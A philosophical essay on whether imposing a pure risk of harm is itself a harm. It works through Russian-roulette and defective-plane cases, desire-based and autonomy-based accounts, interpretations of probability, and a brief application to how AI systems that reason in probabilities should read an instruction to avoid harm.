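# Is Imposing a Risk Itself a Harm? The Philosophical Dispute and What It Means for AI Systems That Reason in Probabilities

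## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of risk is the part of moral and legal philosophy that deals with conduct that might hurt someone, whether or not it does. Driving, surgery and running a chemical plant all expose people to risks of harm that usually doesn't occur. Moral philosophers long worked with examples in which everybody knows what will happen. Placani (2017) observes in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that until fairly recently they largely overlooked the problems peculiar to risk. One dispute that has since developed is whether exposing someone to a danger harms them even if the danger never causes an injury or other loss.

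Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a case called Roulette. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, aims a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The hammer falls on an empty chamber. Target does not wake up, and Shooter never plays again.

If Shooter confessed at breakfast, Target might well be frightened, buy a lock, spend her nights at friends' houses or move out. Nobody disputes that these are ordinary harms, but they come from the confession, and Shooter might never confess. Without them, only a pure risk remains, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the sense that matters here, which Rowe gives in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, a pure risk does not lead to the harm it threatens, and the potential victim has no beliefs about it. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, uses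 the term slightly more broadly, calling a risk pure if it merely fails to materialise, which leaves room for distress. Rowe's stricter sense makes the question harder because it removes every effect that Target could notice.

Did Shooter harm her? Bowen takes it as agreed that Shooter's act matters morally, then asks separately whether risk is itself harmful and whether its harmfulness is why it matters. Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second if risk harms people only occasionally but matters almost always.

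Some philosophers, including Claire Finkelstein, hold that people prefer not to be at risk, so Shooter harms Target by frustrating that preference. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, and Placani locate the harm in lost options or injured dignity. Stephen Perry, Rowe and Bowen think that only outcomes harm people, and a defender of that view can add that Shooter wronged Target without harming her. It is also unclear which view is more widely held. Maheshwari says it is a popular view that pure risking is wrong because risk is harmful, while Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, says the dominant view is that people exposed to risk suffer no harm.

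Bowen distinguishes outcome harm from risk harm. The outcome harm is the injury or loss that a risk threatens, if it occurs. In Roulette, it would have been Target's death. The risk harm is whatever harm there is in the exposure itself. Everyone accepts that outcome harms exist, so the dispute is over whether risk harms do.

### Two accounts of harm

Bowen uses the counterfactual account of harm, on which an event harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. In Roulette, this means comparing Target's actual life with the life she would have had if Shooter had stayed in bed. In both, she wakes at the same hour in the same health and has the same day, so on this account Shooter's act does not seem to harm her.

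This is not quite a proof, though, because "worse off" needs a theory of what makes a life go well, and the counterfactual account does not supply one. If getting what one wants is part of a good life, and Target wants nobody to play roulette with her, then Shooter did leave her worse off in one respect, even though she will never discover it. Bowen therefore distinguishes the measure of harm (the comparison with what would have happened) from its currency (wellbeing, desires or something else), and much of the dispute over pure risk is about the currency.

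On the counterfactual account, harm does not require an agent, so a tree that the wind blows over can harm someone just as much as a tree that a person drops. The victim doesn't have to be an agent either, so Bowen's dog can be harmed. The account is also morally neutral, since a person who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

The counterfactual account also has a well-known difficulty. Suppose Ann shoots Beth, and if Ann had not, Anna would have. Beth is no worse off than she would have been, yet surely Ann harmed her. Partly for reasons like this, some philosophers now prefer a causal account. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends one version, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off. Perry compares the victim's condition with how she was before, rather than with how she would have been.

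The other definition, from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that a harm is a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Feinberg divides these into welfare interests and ulterior interests. Welfare interests, such as physical health and freedom from coercion, are what people need before they can pursue much of anything. Ulterior interests are the pursuits themselves, such as a career or political power. Rowe says that Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all adopt Feinberg's account and have welfare interests in mind when they claim that a risk can harm.

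The two definitions overlap a good deal, because a setback has to be measured from some baseline and Feinberg's own test for one is counterfactual. But Feinberg's account lets a philosopher assess a single interest, while the counterfactual account considers how well off the person is overall. Suppose a man breaks his ankle and in hospital meets the woman he marries. If he is better off overall because of the fall, then on the counterfactual account the fall did not harm him, though his interest in an unbroken ankle has plainly suffered. For Roulette, the question is then whether Target has any interest that a bare risk can damage, and the defenders of risk harm have each proposed a candidate.

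### Harming, wronging and blame

Most readers feel strongly about Shooter, but that feeling may be a judgment that someone was wronged rather than harmed. To wrong a person is to breach what one owes her, whether or not this leaves her worse off. In Rowe's example, a drunk driver, Beth, swerves past a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices. Several respectable theories imply that Beth wrongs Adam. On Feinberg's, a person wrongs another by violating the other's right without justification or excuse. On a contractualist theory, Beth wrongs Adam by failing to treat him as someone to whom she owes a justification. Neither theory requires that Adam be injured.

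Harm without wrong is just as common. Lightning harms people and wrongs nobody, and the same goes for justified self-defence.

Placani calls an action wrongful when, on the balance of reasons, one ought not to perform it, and treats culpability, or blameworthiness, as depending on the state of mind behind it. A nurse who gives a dangerous dose from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled does something she ought not to do, but nobody would blame her. Feinberg's definition would not count her as wronging the patient, because she has an excuse, but philosophers in these debates do not always use "wrong" his way. Shooter acted wrongly and, having no such excuse, deserves blame, even if she harmed no one.

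### What "one in six" means

Shooter's revolver has six chambers and one bullet, so the risk to Target was one in six. The meaning of that number depends on which concept of probability we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three broad concepts: a person's confidence, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis, and a physical feature of the world.

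If the one in six is a credence, it is Shooter's degree of belief that the gun will fire. A traditional way to measure credence is by betting. Hers is one in six if she would buy or sell, for a sixth of a unit, a bet that pays one unit if the gun fires. Credences differ from person to person. A friend who glimpsed where the bullet stopped might have a credence near zero, and Target, who is asleep, has no opinion.

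An evidence-relative probability is the probability that a body of evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. If Shooter were drunk and certain that she could never kill a friend, her credence would be zero, but the evidence of one bullet and six chambers would still support one in six. Bowen's remark about the odds in Roulette uses this kind of probability, since it appeals to the best available evidence. Anyone using an evidence-relative probability has to specify whose evidence counts, because including the friend's glimpse changes the figure. Rowe describes Oberdiek's later work as using the evidence that a reasonable person would use.

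Relative frequency is the share of trials in which something happens. It is hard to apply to Roulette because Shooter plays only once and the gun doesn't fire, so the frequency in her own games is zero. To get one in six, we have to pool her game with other people's or imagine the game repeated forever. But games with this revolver, games with this make of revolver, and games with drunk players may all have different frequencies, and the idea of frequency doesn't determine which group is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who identified probability with frequency in an endless series, accepted that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all". This matters because Rowe finds that Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all rely on relative frequency in some form.

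Finally, objective chance is a feature of the world, not of anyone's information about it. On one version, the revolver and the spin together have a physical tendency, of strength one in six, to bring the loaded chamber under the hammer. In Roulette, the cylinder stops with the bullet elsewhere, so by the time Shooter pulls the trigger, the chance that Target will be killed is zero. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is doubtful that even the spin had a one-in-six chance of bringing the bullet under the hammer, because the exact push fixed where the cylinder would stop. The philosopher David Lewis held that determinism rules out chances between zero and one. Others disagree, and Rowe assumes for the sake of argument that determinism is compatible with such chances.

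These notions usually go together, but in one of Rowe's cases they don't. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, intending to kill him. She reasonably believes she has loaded one live round, but the round is a blank. Had the gun gone off, Adam would have been unhurt. The table gives the probability of a fatal shot in Roulette at two moments, and then in Beth's case.

| Kind of probability | Roulette, before the spin | Roulette, after the cylinder stops | Beth's blank |
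|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of the person with the gun | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Evidence-relative, on that person's evidence | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Relative frequency | About 1/6 among one-bullet games | About 1/6 among one-bullet games; 0 among games where the bullet stopped elsewhere | 0 among games with blanks |
| Objective chance | 1/6, if a spin can have such a chance | 0 | 0 |

We therefore can't say whether Beth put Adam at risk until we specify which kind of probability a risk is. Two people can disagree about whether a risk harms someone simply because one is thinking of Beth's beliefs and the other of the gun.

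### What depends on the answer

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Feinberg's version treats the prevention of harm as a good reason for a criminal statute. If pure risk is a harm, either version explains why the state may stop Shooter. But the principle would then also apply to many ordinary activities, because, as Placani points out, driving, eating and even walking can be risky. The general problem, which McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi describe in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, is that a liberal who relies on the harm principle has to define "harm" narrowly enough that the principle still protects liberty.

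Compensation raises a similar problem. Many people think that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those who suffered a loss, and this is broadly the rule in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Rowe notes that many more actions would require compensation if risks were harms. Bowen cites *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, a 1987 English case about a patient's lost chance of recovery, as one in which the court needed to know whether risks are harms. David McCarthy's proposal avoids the question by making people liable for imposing risks whether or not risks are harms. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend that proposal against the charge that it does not fit the law of negligence.

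A right not to be tortured is stronger than a right not to be slapped, and many theories explain this by the greater harm torture would do. Target's right that Shooter leave her alone also seems very strong. If a round of Russian roulette in which the gun doesn't fire does her no harm, those theories need another way to measure the strength of her right.

The view that only outcomes harm has its oddest result in self-defence. Most theories permit defensive force only when the harm it does is in proportion to the harm it averts. A third housemate might break Shooter's wrist to knock the gun away when the chamber is empty. If only outcomes harm, the third housemate has averted no harm, so the force was disproportionate and Shooter would have been entitled to fight back. Hardly anyone wants to accept that conclusion. Bowen denies that risk is harmful and insists that a theorist who does so still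 has replies in all these cases, but concedes that moral theory would be easier if risk were harmful.

### Risk profiles and the instruction to avoid harm

The same ambiguity arises for anyone who builds an AI system that reasons in probabilities. Such a system has a world model, which represents how things are and predicts what each action would lead to. If the model's probabilities are explicit, it produces a distribution for each action, listing the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The part of the distribution that concerns harms is the action's risk profile. When Shooter pulls the trigger, the profile is roughly one sixth death and five sixths nothing. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so if the death is scored at 600, the expected harm is 100. A certain injury scored at 100 has the same expected harm but a very different profile.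 The model cannot produce the outcome itself, because there isn't one yet when the system chooses. A designer who tells the system to avoid harm therefore has to decide whether "harm" refers to the distribution or the outcome. If it refers to the distribution, pulling the trigger is a harm whichever chamber comes up. If it refers to the outcome, five pulls in six harm nobody, and the designer needs a separate rule for how much probability of harm the system may accept. The decision also affects how somebody reviews the system's record. Shooter's action was terrible when judged ex ante, before the outcome is settled. In an ex post review, with the outcome known, a log that counts only injuries would show nothing if the chamber was empty.

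## Risk as a harm because people have reason to avoid it

If a bare risk can damage any of Target's interests, the most obvious one is her interest in not being at risk. Most people seem to have this interest. They fit smoke alarms, wear seat belts and pay more for safer cars, and if someone asked Target whether she minded a round of roulette over her bed, she would say yes. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues from this preference that exposure to risk is itself a harm, whether or not an injury follows.

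### From a lottery ticket to a defective plane

One of her examples is a plane with a defective engine. The owner has neglected to repair it and takes passengers up anyway. Suppose that the plane lands safely and nobody ever tells them about the engine. Finkelstein holds that the owner harmed every passenger and that the safe landing does not undo the harm. (If the plane crashes, she thinks, the greater loss absorbs the harm of the risk.) The argument runs roughly like this:

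1. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks that they do not want. The passengers would rather have flown in a sound plane, and there is nothing eccentric about that.
2. A chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. Someone who gives you a lottery ticket has given you something, even if the ticket loses.
3. Harms and benefits are symmetrical in this respect, so a chance of a harm is itself a harm.
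4. Exposure to an unwanted risk therefore lowers a person's baseline welfare, meaning how well off she is before we count anything that the risk goes on to cause.

A student essay in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013) defends the theory and calls the ticket-holder's gain a "chance benefit". But the lottery ticket makes the second step look easier than it is. A ticket has a price, and its holder can sell it before the draw or spend the week imagining what she would do with the money. A pure risk has no counterpart to any of this. A closer parallel would be a ticket that an uncle buys in his niece's name, never mentions, and throws away when it loses. Finkelstein can say that the niece benefited because she had a chance at a fortune until the draw, but many people would say that she got nothing. If they are right, the symmetry works against Finkelstein, because it implies that the risk did not harm Target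 either.

The kind of interest the first step refers to also matters. Bowen reads Finkelstein as claiming that people want not to be at risk, that a risk frustrates this desire, and that frustrated desires make a life go worse. He calls this the Desire Explanation. It fits most easily with a desire theory of wellbeing, on which a person's wellbeing consists entirely in getting what she wants, but it works on any theory that counts frustrated desires as one bad thing among others. Because Target is asleep and has no thoughts about the risk, Bowen counts as her actual desires the ones she would have if someone asked her.

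Rowe and Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, instead place Finkelstein with Feinberg, so that the harm is a setback to a legitimate interest. This reading better accounts for a newborn passenger, who has no preferences about engines but surely has an interest in staying safe. However, Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, maintains that although every harm is a setback to an interest, some setbacks to interests are not harms. For example, a runner who comes second has lost something she had a real stake in, but it would be odd to say that the winner harmed her. If Perry is right, Finkelstein has to show both that risk sets back an interest and that this setback is a harm.

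### Why the risk has to be objective

For Finkelstein's conclusion to hold, the engine itself must make the passengers worse off, even though they believe that all is well and the owner may too. If a risk were just somebody's credence, an owner would harm his passengers by worrying about a sound engine. Rowe objects more generally that one person's belief cannot set back another person's interests. Finkelstein therefore needs a risk that exists whatever anybody believes, and she takes it to be a relative frequency.

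On this view the passengers belong to a group, people who fly in defective planes, in which deaths are more frequent than among people who fly in sound ones, and they would rather belong to the safer group. The reference class problem returns here because the passengers also belong to other groups, such as people who flew that morning and people whose planes landed safely, and nobody in the last group died. Suppose one passenger prefers not to run a risk above one in a thousand. By the same act, the owner frustrated that preference if we count by one group and respected it if we count by another. A broken arm, by contrast, is broken whichever group we put the person in. Finkelstein can answer that people flying with defective engines are the right group because the engine might have killed them. But then the bad condition of the engine seems to matter in itself, and the frequency is just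 evidence of it.

Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that American regulators have no normative basis for considering risk in this frequentist sense and should stop doing so, although the Supreme Court encouraged them to consider it in a 1980 decision about benzene. He also thinks that imposing such a risk should not be a tort or a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

Stefánsson would keep the claim that risk can harm people but replace the frequencies with a different kind of probability. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, he takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know. No such reasoner has to exist, because the probability depends only on the facts, much as temperature does. He thinks a high enough probability of a heart attack can damage a person's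 interest in safety even if she doesn't know about it, just as a high temperature can make it unsafe for her to go for a run. His example is a woman who has a heart condition that would kill her under enough stress, but who never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition.

This avoids having to choose a group, but whether a risk exists then depends on how much an ideal reasoner could know. Stefánsson accepts that if somebody could predict with certainty that the harm will not occur, its probability is zero and nobody is at risk. This has an awkward result in Roulette. Once the cylinder stops, an ideal reasoner would surely know where the bullet is. So when Shooter pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, Target is not at risk and Shooter does not harm her. At most, Shooter harmed her by spinning the cylinder, and only if nobody could have predicted where it would stop.

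*LEX LOCI 2013* describes a similar objection that Perry raised to Finkelstein. He argues that in a deterministic universe someone with full information could tell from the start which exposures would end in injury, and that the others set back no interest. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcome harms are the only harms that can call for compensation, and that it gives no reason against compensating people for risk. She has a point, because Perry sorts the cases by their outcomes, and the two disagree about whether outcomes are all that counts. But Perry can still fairly ask what the uninjured passengers lost, and Finkelstein has to answer that they lost something they wanted, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

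### What a preference proves

The best evidence that people are worse off when they are at risk is that they will give something up to be safe. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this evidence was insufficient because we can prefer a minor harm to a risk of a major one without the risk itself being a harm (*The Realm of Rights*, 1990, cited by Oberdiek).

A person living in a house wired with explosives might sensibly prefer a broken finger to another night there. It does not follow that a night there, if nothing explodes, is a worse harm than a broken finger, or that it is a harm at all.

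Having reason to avoid a risk does not show that the risk is itself a harm. In Roulette, the expected harm is 100, so a sensible person would accept an injury scored at 20 to avoid the risk. The badness and probability of death fully explain that choice, so we don't need to suppose that being at risk is a further harm with its own score. People also have strong preferences about things that do not harm them. A mother might accept a broken finger to spare a stranger's child from losing an arm, even though the child's injury would not harm her.

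This does not refute Finkelstein, because a desire theorist need not infer the harm from the trade. She can say that a frustrated desire is itself bad for the person who has it, and use the broken finger only to measure how strong the desire is. Her argument then depends on whether the desire to avoid risk is one whose frustration is bad for people.

### Mistaken preferences and fully informed ones

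Perry, Adler and Oberdiek have all raised a dilemma for Finkelstein's argument. The desires that count towards wellbeing could be the ones people actually have or the ones they would have if they knew all the facts, and the critics think the argument fails either way.

Actual desires are often mistaken. In a case Bowen calls Cherry Pie, someone wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If getting what he actually wants is good for him, then the pie is good for him, which seems absurd. Oberdiek regards such mistakes as a decisive objection to basing harm on actual desires. Perry objects that people "can prefer or disprefer almost anything", so somebody might prefer the risky option, and on this view the risk would not harm her.

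Suppose instead that only informed desires count. If the man knew about his allergy, he would probably stop wanting the pie, which solves that problem. But full information includes how things turn out. A fully informed Target would know that the hammer was going to fall on an empty chamber, so she would see no danger to object to. In a round that was going to kill her, she would object to being killed, which is an ordinary outcome harm. Oberdiek concludes that from this omniscient point of view "risk just disappears".

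Bowen rejects Finkelstein's conclusion but thinks that she can escape the dilemma. He replies to Perry that a desire theorist should simply accept that a risk doesn't harm someone who doesn't mind it. On a desire theory, what is good for people depends on their attitudes, and many philosophers like the theory for that reason. The pie may be good for the man in one respect but bad for him overall, since the allergic reaction frustrates so many of his other desires. Bowen compares this with a version in which the man eats the pie and falls just as ill without ever having wanted it, which seems slightly worse. But he doubts that this covers every mistake. Someone who picks an option only because he wrongly believes that it will be painless doesn't seem to get anything he wanted.

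Bowen defends the appeal to informed desires by distinguishing information about the circumstances of a choice (ex ante) from information about its result (ex post). Suppose the allergy causes a reaction only half the time. With ex ante information, the man knows that he has the allergy and that the odds are even. With ex post information, he also knows whether this slice will make him ill. The risk disappears only when he knows the result, so a person with good ex ante information can still want to avoid a risk. Target can too, if we imagine that she knows about the revolver, the bullet and the spin but not where the cylinder stopped.

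Determinism is a problem here too, because someone who knew everything about the spin could work out the result. Bowen therefore suggests requiring only reasonable information, and Oberdiek had already allowed that a theory of "sufficiently informed" preferences might leave some room for risk. But we then need to explain why Target may know that one chamber in six is loaded but not which one. The natural answer is that Shooter didn't know either. That makes the harm to Target depend on what Shooter could have known, whereas Finkelstein wanted a risk that did not depend on anyone's information. I suspect a desire theorist can accept this only by giving up relative frequency for an evidence-relative probability.

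### Skiing, ladders and the desire for safety

In his own objection, Bowen accepts that Target's desire not to be at risk is real and that Shooter frustrates it, but he denies that this makes Target worse off. He calls a desire derivative when a person wants something for the sake of something else rather than for its own sake. He thinks that satisfying or frustrating a derivative desire does not by itself affect a person's wellbeing.

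Bowen borrows an example from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good.

Bowen's other case compares two worlds in which he wants the last apple on a tree. In the first, he can reach it from the ground. In the second, he needs a ladder, so he wants a ladder too, and there is one nearby. He gets the apple in both worlds. The second world doesn't seem better for him, even though he satisfies two desires there instead of one. This suggests that satisfying a derivative desire doesn't in itself improve a life.

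Target presumably wants not to be at risk because she does not want to be shot, and nobody shoots her. If no snow fell one winter and Dan skied on machine-made snow instead, his desire for snowfall would be frustrated, but he wanted it to snow only so that he could ski. On Bowen's view, Target has lost no more than Dan would in that case.

The objection is strong against a theory about desires, but its force is less clear against the version of Finkelstein's argument that uses Feinberg's interests. Feinberg's welfare interests are all derivative in a sense, since they serve people's other pursuits, yet damage to them is his central example of harm. A defender of risk harm could say that safety is another such interest, but she would then have to explain what Target needed safety for that night and failed to get. Target slept, woke up and went about her business. Unless there was something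 she could not do or be while Shooter stood over her, her interest in safety seems to be the same as her interest in staying alive, which was not damaged.

### People who want safety for its own sake

It seems fairly obvious to Bowen that the desire for safety is derivative, meaning that people want safety only because they want to avoid injury. He offers a test for anyone who disagrees. Bloggs will receive enough compensation if she is injured to make her rationally indifferent between the injury with the money and no injury at all. The money also covers any anxiety and any general dislike of taking risks. Bloggs still wants not to be at risk of the injury. This seems very strange to Bowen, since she doesn't mind the injury itself if she is compensated. Most people's desire for safety doesn't seem strange in this way, so he infers that theirs is derivative.

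The test does not show that nobody is like Bloggs, and there is some reason to take her seriously. In the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the value of a chance of some good is the value of the good multiplied by its probability. For a good *G* and a probability *x*:

value of a chance *x* of *G* = *x* × value of *G*

On this formula, a chance gets all its value from the good it is a chance of, which is close to what Bowen means by derivative. Bloggs's compensated injury has a value of zero, so any chance of it is also worth zero, and whatever dislike she has left must be a dislike of the risk itself. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* rejects the formula and argues that a chance can permissibly be worth more or less than this. It uses the economist Edi Karni's example of a mountain climber who gets part of her enjoyment from confronting risk.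 Nobody thinks such climbers are confused. If a person can reasonably value some danger beyond what it might lead to, it is hard to see why another person could not value safety in the same way. But the climber enjoys the danger because she knows about it, so she is not much of a guide to people who are asleep.

Suppose Target is one of these people. She wants, for its own sake, never to be put at risk of being shot. On a desire theory, Shooter frustrates that desire and so harms her, which Bowen is willing to accept for the sake of argument. Now suppose a guest is asleep in the same room and wants to be safe only because she wants to go on living. If Shooter plays one round of Russian roulette with each of them and both chambers are empty, the theory implies that Shooter has harmed Target but not the guest.

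Bowen finds this very counterintuitive. He may be too quick to count it against the desire theory, since he answered Perry by saying that harm on such a theory naturally varies with what people want. The case better supports his other conclusion, about why risk matters. What Shooter did to the guest was surely just as serious as what she did to Target. If it matters morally even though it didn't harm the guest, then harm is not what makes a risk matter, even if some risks do harm some people.

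Finkelstein could say that everyone would want safety for its own sake under ideal conditions, but Bowen replies that this assumes what she needs to prove. It could also make the explanation circular. If people under ideal conditions would want safety because they saw that putting them at risk matters morally, their desire could not be what makes it matter.

### Zhou's defence of the desire-based account

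Zhou admits that the desire-based account is widely unpopular and tries to revive it in a 2024 paper. The paper first renews the case for the account in light of recent work. It then addresses what Zhou considers the most formidable objection, that there is no such thing as risk harm, and finally answers the complaint that accepting risk harm would have unwelcome consequences.

Zhou's Cambridge thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), gives one such account. A person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before, and how well off she is depends on her wellbeing. The risk of an event is the probability that it will occur. Given a desire-based account of wellbeing, exposure to an unwanted risk can by itself harm someone. In Roulette, Target is at first safe from Shooter, as she wants to be. When Shooter spins the cylinder, the probability that Target will die rises to one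 in six, which makes her worse off. When the hammer falls on an empty chamber, she is back where she started, but on this account she suffered a harm that lasted a few seconds.

The comparison with an earlier time has one clear advantage over the counterfactual account. Suppose another housemate would have played the same game that night if Shooter had not. Target would have faced the same risk anyway, so on the counterfactual account Shooter's round leaves her no worse off. But she is worse off than she was before Shooter came in. Zhou's causal account of harming, also from 2024, uses the same baseline.

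But changing the baseline does not answer Bowen's point about Dan and the snow. That point is about which desires count towards wellbeing, so it applies whether we compare Target's wellbeing with what it was earlier or with what it would have been otherwise. To answer it, a desire theorist has to hold either that frustrating derivative desires is bad for people, and then explain away the ladder case, or that people want safety for its own sake more often than Bowen thinks.

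Zhou's central claim in the 2024 paper, that people exposed to unwanted risks *can* suffer harm, is also fairly modest. A few people with Bloggs's tastes would be enough to make it true. The claim contradicts Bowen's stronger conclusion that risk is never harmful, but it is compatible with his weaker conclusion that risk often matters morally when it does no harm. For instance, the newborn on the defective plane has no wishes about engines, so the risk to her is not unwanted.

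## Risk as a loss of safe options, security or dignity

If a pure risk harms the newborn on the plane, or a sleeper who wants safety only to stay alive, then each must lose something other than a thing she wanted. She might lose an option. Dan wanted snow so that he could ski, but then stayed at home. Bowen concludes that the snow did Dan no good, but mentions that it gave him the option of skiing, which is a reason to think otherwise. Options may be good to have even if we never use them. If so, a person can lose something when an option disappears, even one she was never going to take.

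### The hidden trap

Oberdiek starts from a puzzle about negligence. We blame people for imposing risks carelessly, which makes sense only if imposing a risk needs a justification. An injury would explain that need, but a pure risk causes none. Oberdiek instead explains the need by appealing to autonomy, as the philosopher Joseph Raz understands it. On Raz's view, people exercise autonomy by choosing, so they need a variety of acceptable options. A prisoner whose cell has an unlocked door onto a ten-storey drop has little choice about staying, because the only alternative is unacceptable. Under this requirement, which Bowen calls Adequate Range, a choice is autonomous only if the person has an adequate range of valuable options.

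An option has to be reasonably safe to be acceptable, so a risk can take options away by making them unsafe. Oberdiek compares this to hiding a trap on a footpath. People can still walk down the path, but the trap "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option" of stepping on that spot. A woman who always walks home by the road and never hears about the trap has still lost a safe path, and enough traps would leave her with no autonomy.

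This changes the comparison that made Roulette look harmless. Target's night was identical to the one she would have had if Shooter had stayed in bed, and the woman's walk is identical to the one she would have taken if nobody had laid the trap. But the trap removed her option of taking the path safely, and Oberdiek's argument depends on that loss. Someone can accept this argument and keep the counterfactual account of harm. If having options is part of a good life, then someone with fewer of them is worse off than she would have been, even if she does and feels exactly the same things.

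Oberdiek calls the loss a nonmaterial harm, to distinguish it from injury, property damage and distress. The law professor Anthony Sebok, reviewing the paper for Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that such a risk may leave the victim's "experiential or biological life" alone and still affect her "normative life". This idea comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that much of a person's life takes place outside his body and mind. The usual example is a man whose friends betray him behind his back. Sebok adds that the proposal allows Oberdiek to reconcile the common opinion that we care about risk only because we care about injuries with another common opinion, that a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian he almost hits, even if she is neither hurt nor frightened.

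John Locke has a case that helps Oberdiek's argument, though Oberdiek doesn't discuss it. Kenneth Simons, another legal scholar, raises it in a 2018 Jotwell review of Oberdiek's later book, *Imposing Risk*. A man wakes in a room, finds someone there whose conversation he enjoys, and happily stays. Unknown to him, the door is locked. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay". Most people would agree that the man lacks some freedom, although the lock makes no difference to how he spends his time.

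In his 2012 paper, Oberdiek claims only that imposing a risk *can* diminish autonomy and so *can* be a nonmaterial harm. He concedes in a note that a trap in a remote forest takes no autonomy from someone who spends his life in a city. But a trap may diminish a person's autonomy even if it leaves him many options besides what he is already doing. Oberdiek discusses where to draw the line in an earlier article.

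### Whose evidence makes an option unsafe

Unlike a trap, which is a physical object, a risk is a probability, so Oberdiek has to say which kind of probability he means. According to Simons, Oberdiek finds both credences and frequencies inadequate. If risk were a matter of credence, we could not fault a driver who ignored clear signs of danger and sincerely thought he was safe. Frequencies avoid that problem, but the reference class problem makes them of little use to someone deciding what to do.

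Oberdiek's solution is an evidence-relative probability, based on what a reasonable person would believe after taking reasonable care to look into the facts. He thinks we must also describe the risk in a way we could justify to the people we put at risk, which means using its gravest description. On this view, the risk to a West Virginia coal miner is the risk miners face underground, not the average risk for everyone who lives in coal country. Simons likes the reasonable-person standard but cannot tell how narrowly the gravest description should define the group, since inattentive miners run a higher risk than careful ones, and miners who are already ill run a higher risk still.

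The trap analogy fits this choice less well. A trap in the ground is dangerous regardless of what anyone has reason to believe, and Rowe objects that a risk that depends on somebody's evidence cannot interfere with a person's options the way the trap does.

### Whether the options are really gone

Sebok objects that to say a risk "limits" someone's options "is to speak metaphorically twice over" (Jotwell). First, the wrongdoer often leaves the victim with as many choices as before and only makes a bad result more likely. Second, the risk passes. Suppose you are eating dinner, and someone you have not noticed points a revolver at you with one bullet in its six chambers, pulls the trigger and gets a click. For a moment your plans, such as finishing dinner and staying alive, were more likely to fail. But they didn't, and afterwards you have every option you had when you sat down. Sebok asks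 in what sense your autonomy was altered.

Oberdiek's wording partly answers the first point. He says that the trap, more accurately, makes an option unacceptable, so it doesn't matter that the option still exists. On the second point, a temporary loss is still a loss. If somebody unlocks Locke's door before the conversation ends, the man still could not have left during the previous hour. But this reply is much less convincing when the loss lasts a second rather than an hour. If the harm to the diner is one second without safe options, it is about as bad as a door that sticks for a second, which is a very implausible estimate of how badly the gunman treated the diner.

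Simons raises a related worry that the number of options a risk closes off may not match how serious the risk is. A man is sitting in a chair and means to stay there for a while. In one version, somebody fires a gun that will kill him only if he sits perfectly still. In another, somebody sets up a contraption that will kill him if he moves at all. The gun closes off one option and the contraption closes off all but one, so the contraption seems far worse for his autonomy. But surely the gun is the more serious threat to him, because he is about to do the one thing it makes fatal.

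Oberdiek could say that options don't all count equally and that the option of sitting still matters most to a man who wants to sit still. That seems right, but if we give an option more weight the more likely the man is to take it, our measure of lost autonomy will rise and fall with the probability that he dies. It would be simpler to say that the gun is worse because it is more likely to kill him.

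In another of Simons's cases, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does will make that more or less likely. It is hard to say which of his options the surgeon has made less safe. If they are all unsafe because he might bleed to death during any of them, then "losing safe options" is just another way of saying that he is in danger, which doesn't explain why being in danger is a harm. Simons still thinks the account may identify one of many reasons why imposing a risk is wrong.

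### Chooser, the sleeper and the infant

Bowen tests the autonomy account with a case called Two Doors. Chooser has to pick between doors A and B, which stand for two valuable things she could do. Locker has secretly locked B, but Chooser goes through A. If Adequate Range is true and autonomy is part of wellbeing, Locker harmed her even though she got the option she chose.

Both assumptions are open to dispute. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain affect wellbeing, will deny that Chooser is worse off. Some philosophers also think that whether a choice is autonomous depends on how the person came to make it. Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice isn't voluntary if the person made it *because* she had no acceptable alternative. She treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and decide which to act on. Chooser thought both doors were open, so she didn't take A for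 lack of an alternative, and on this view the lock need not have affected her autonomy. Bowen does not say who is right. He points out that only people who accept Adequate Range can use Oberdiek's explanation, and he thinks an answer to the question of risk harm is less attractive if it rests on such a controversial premise.

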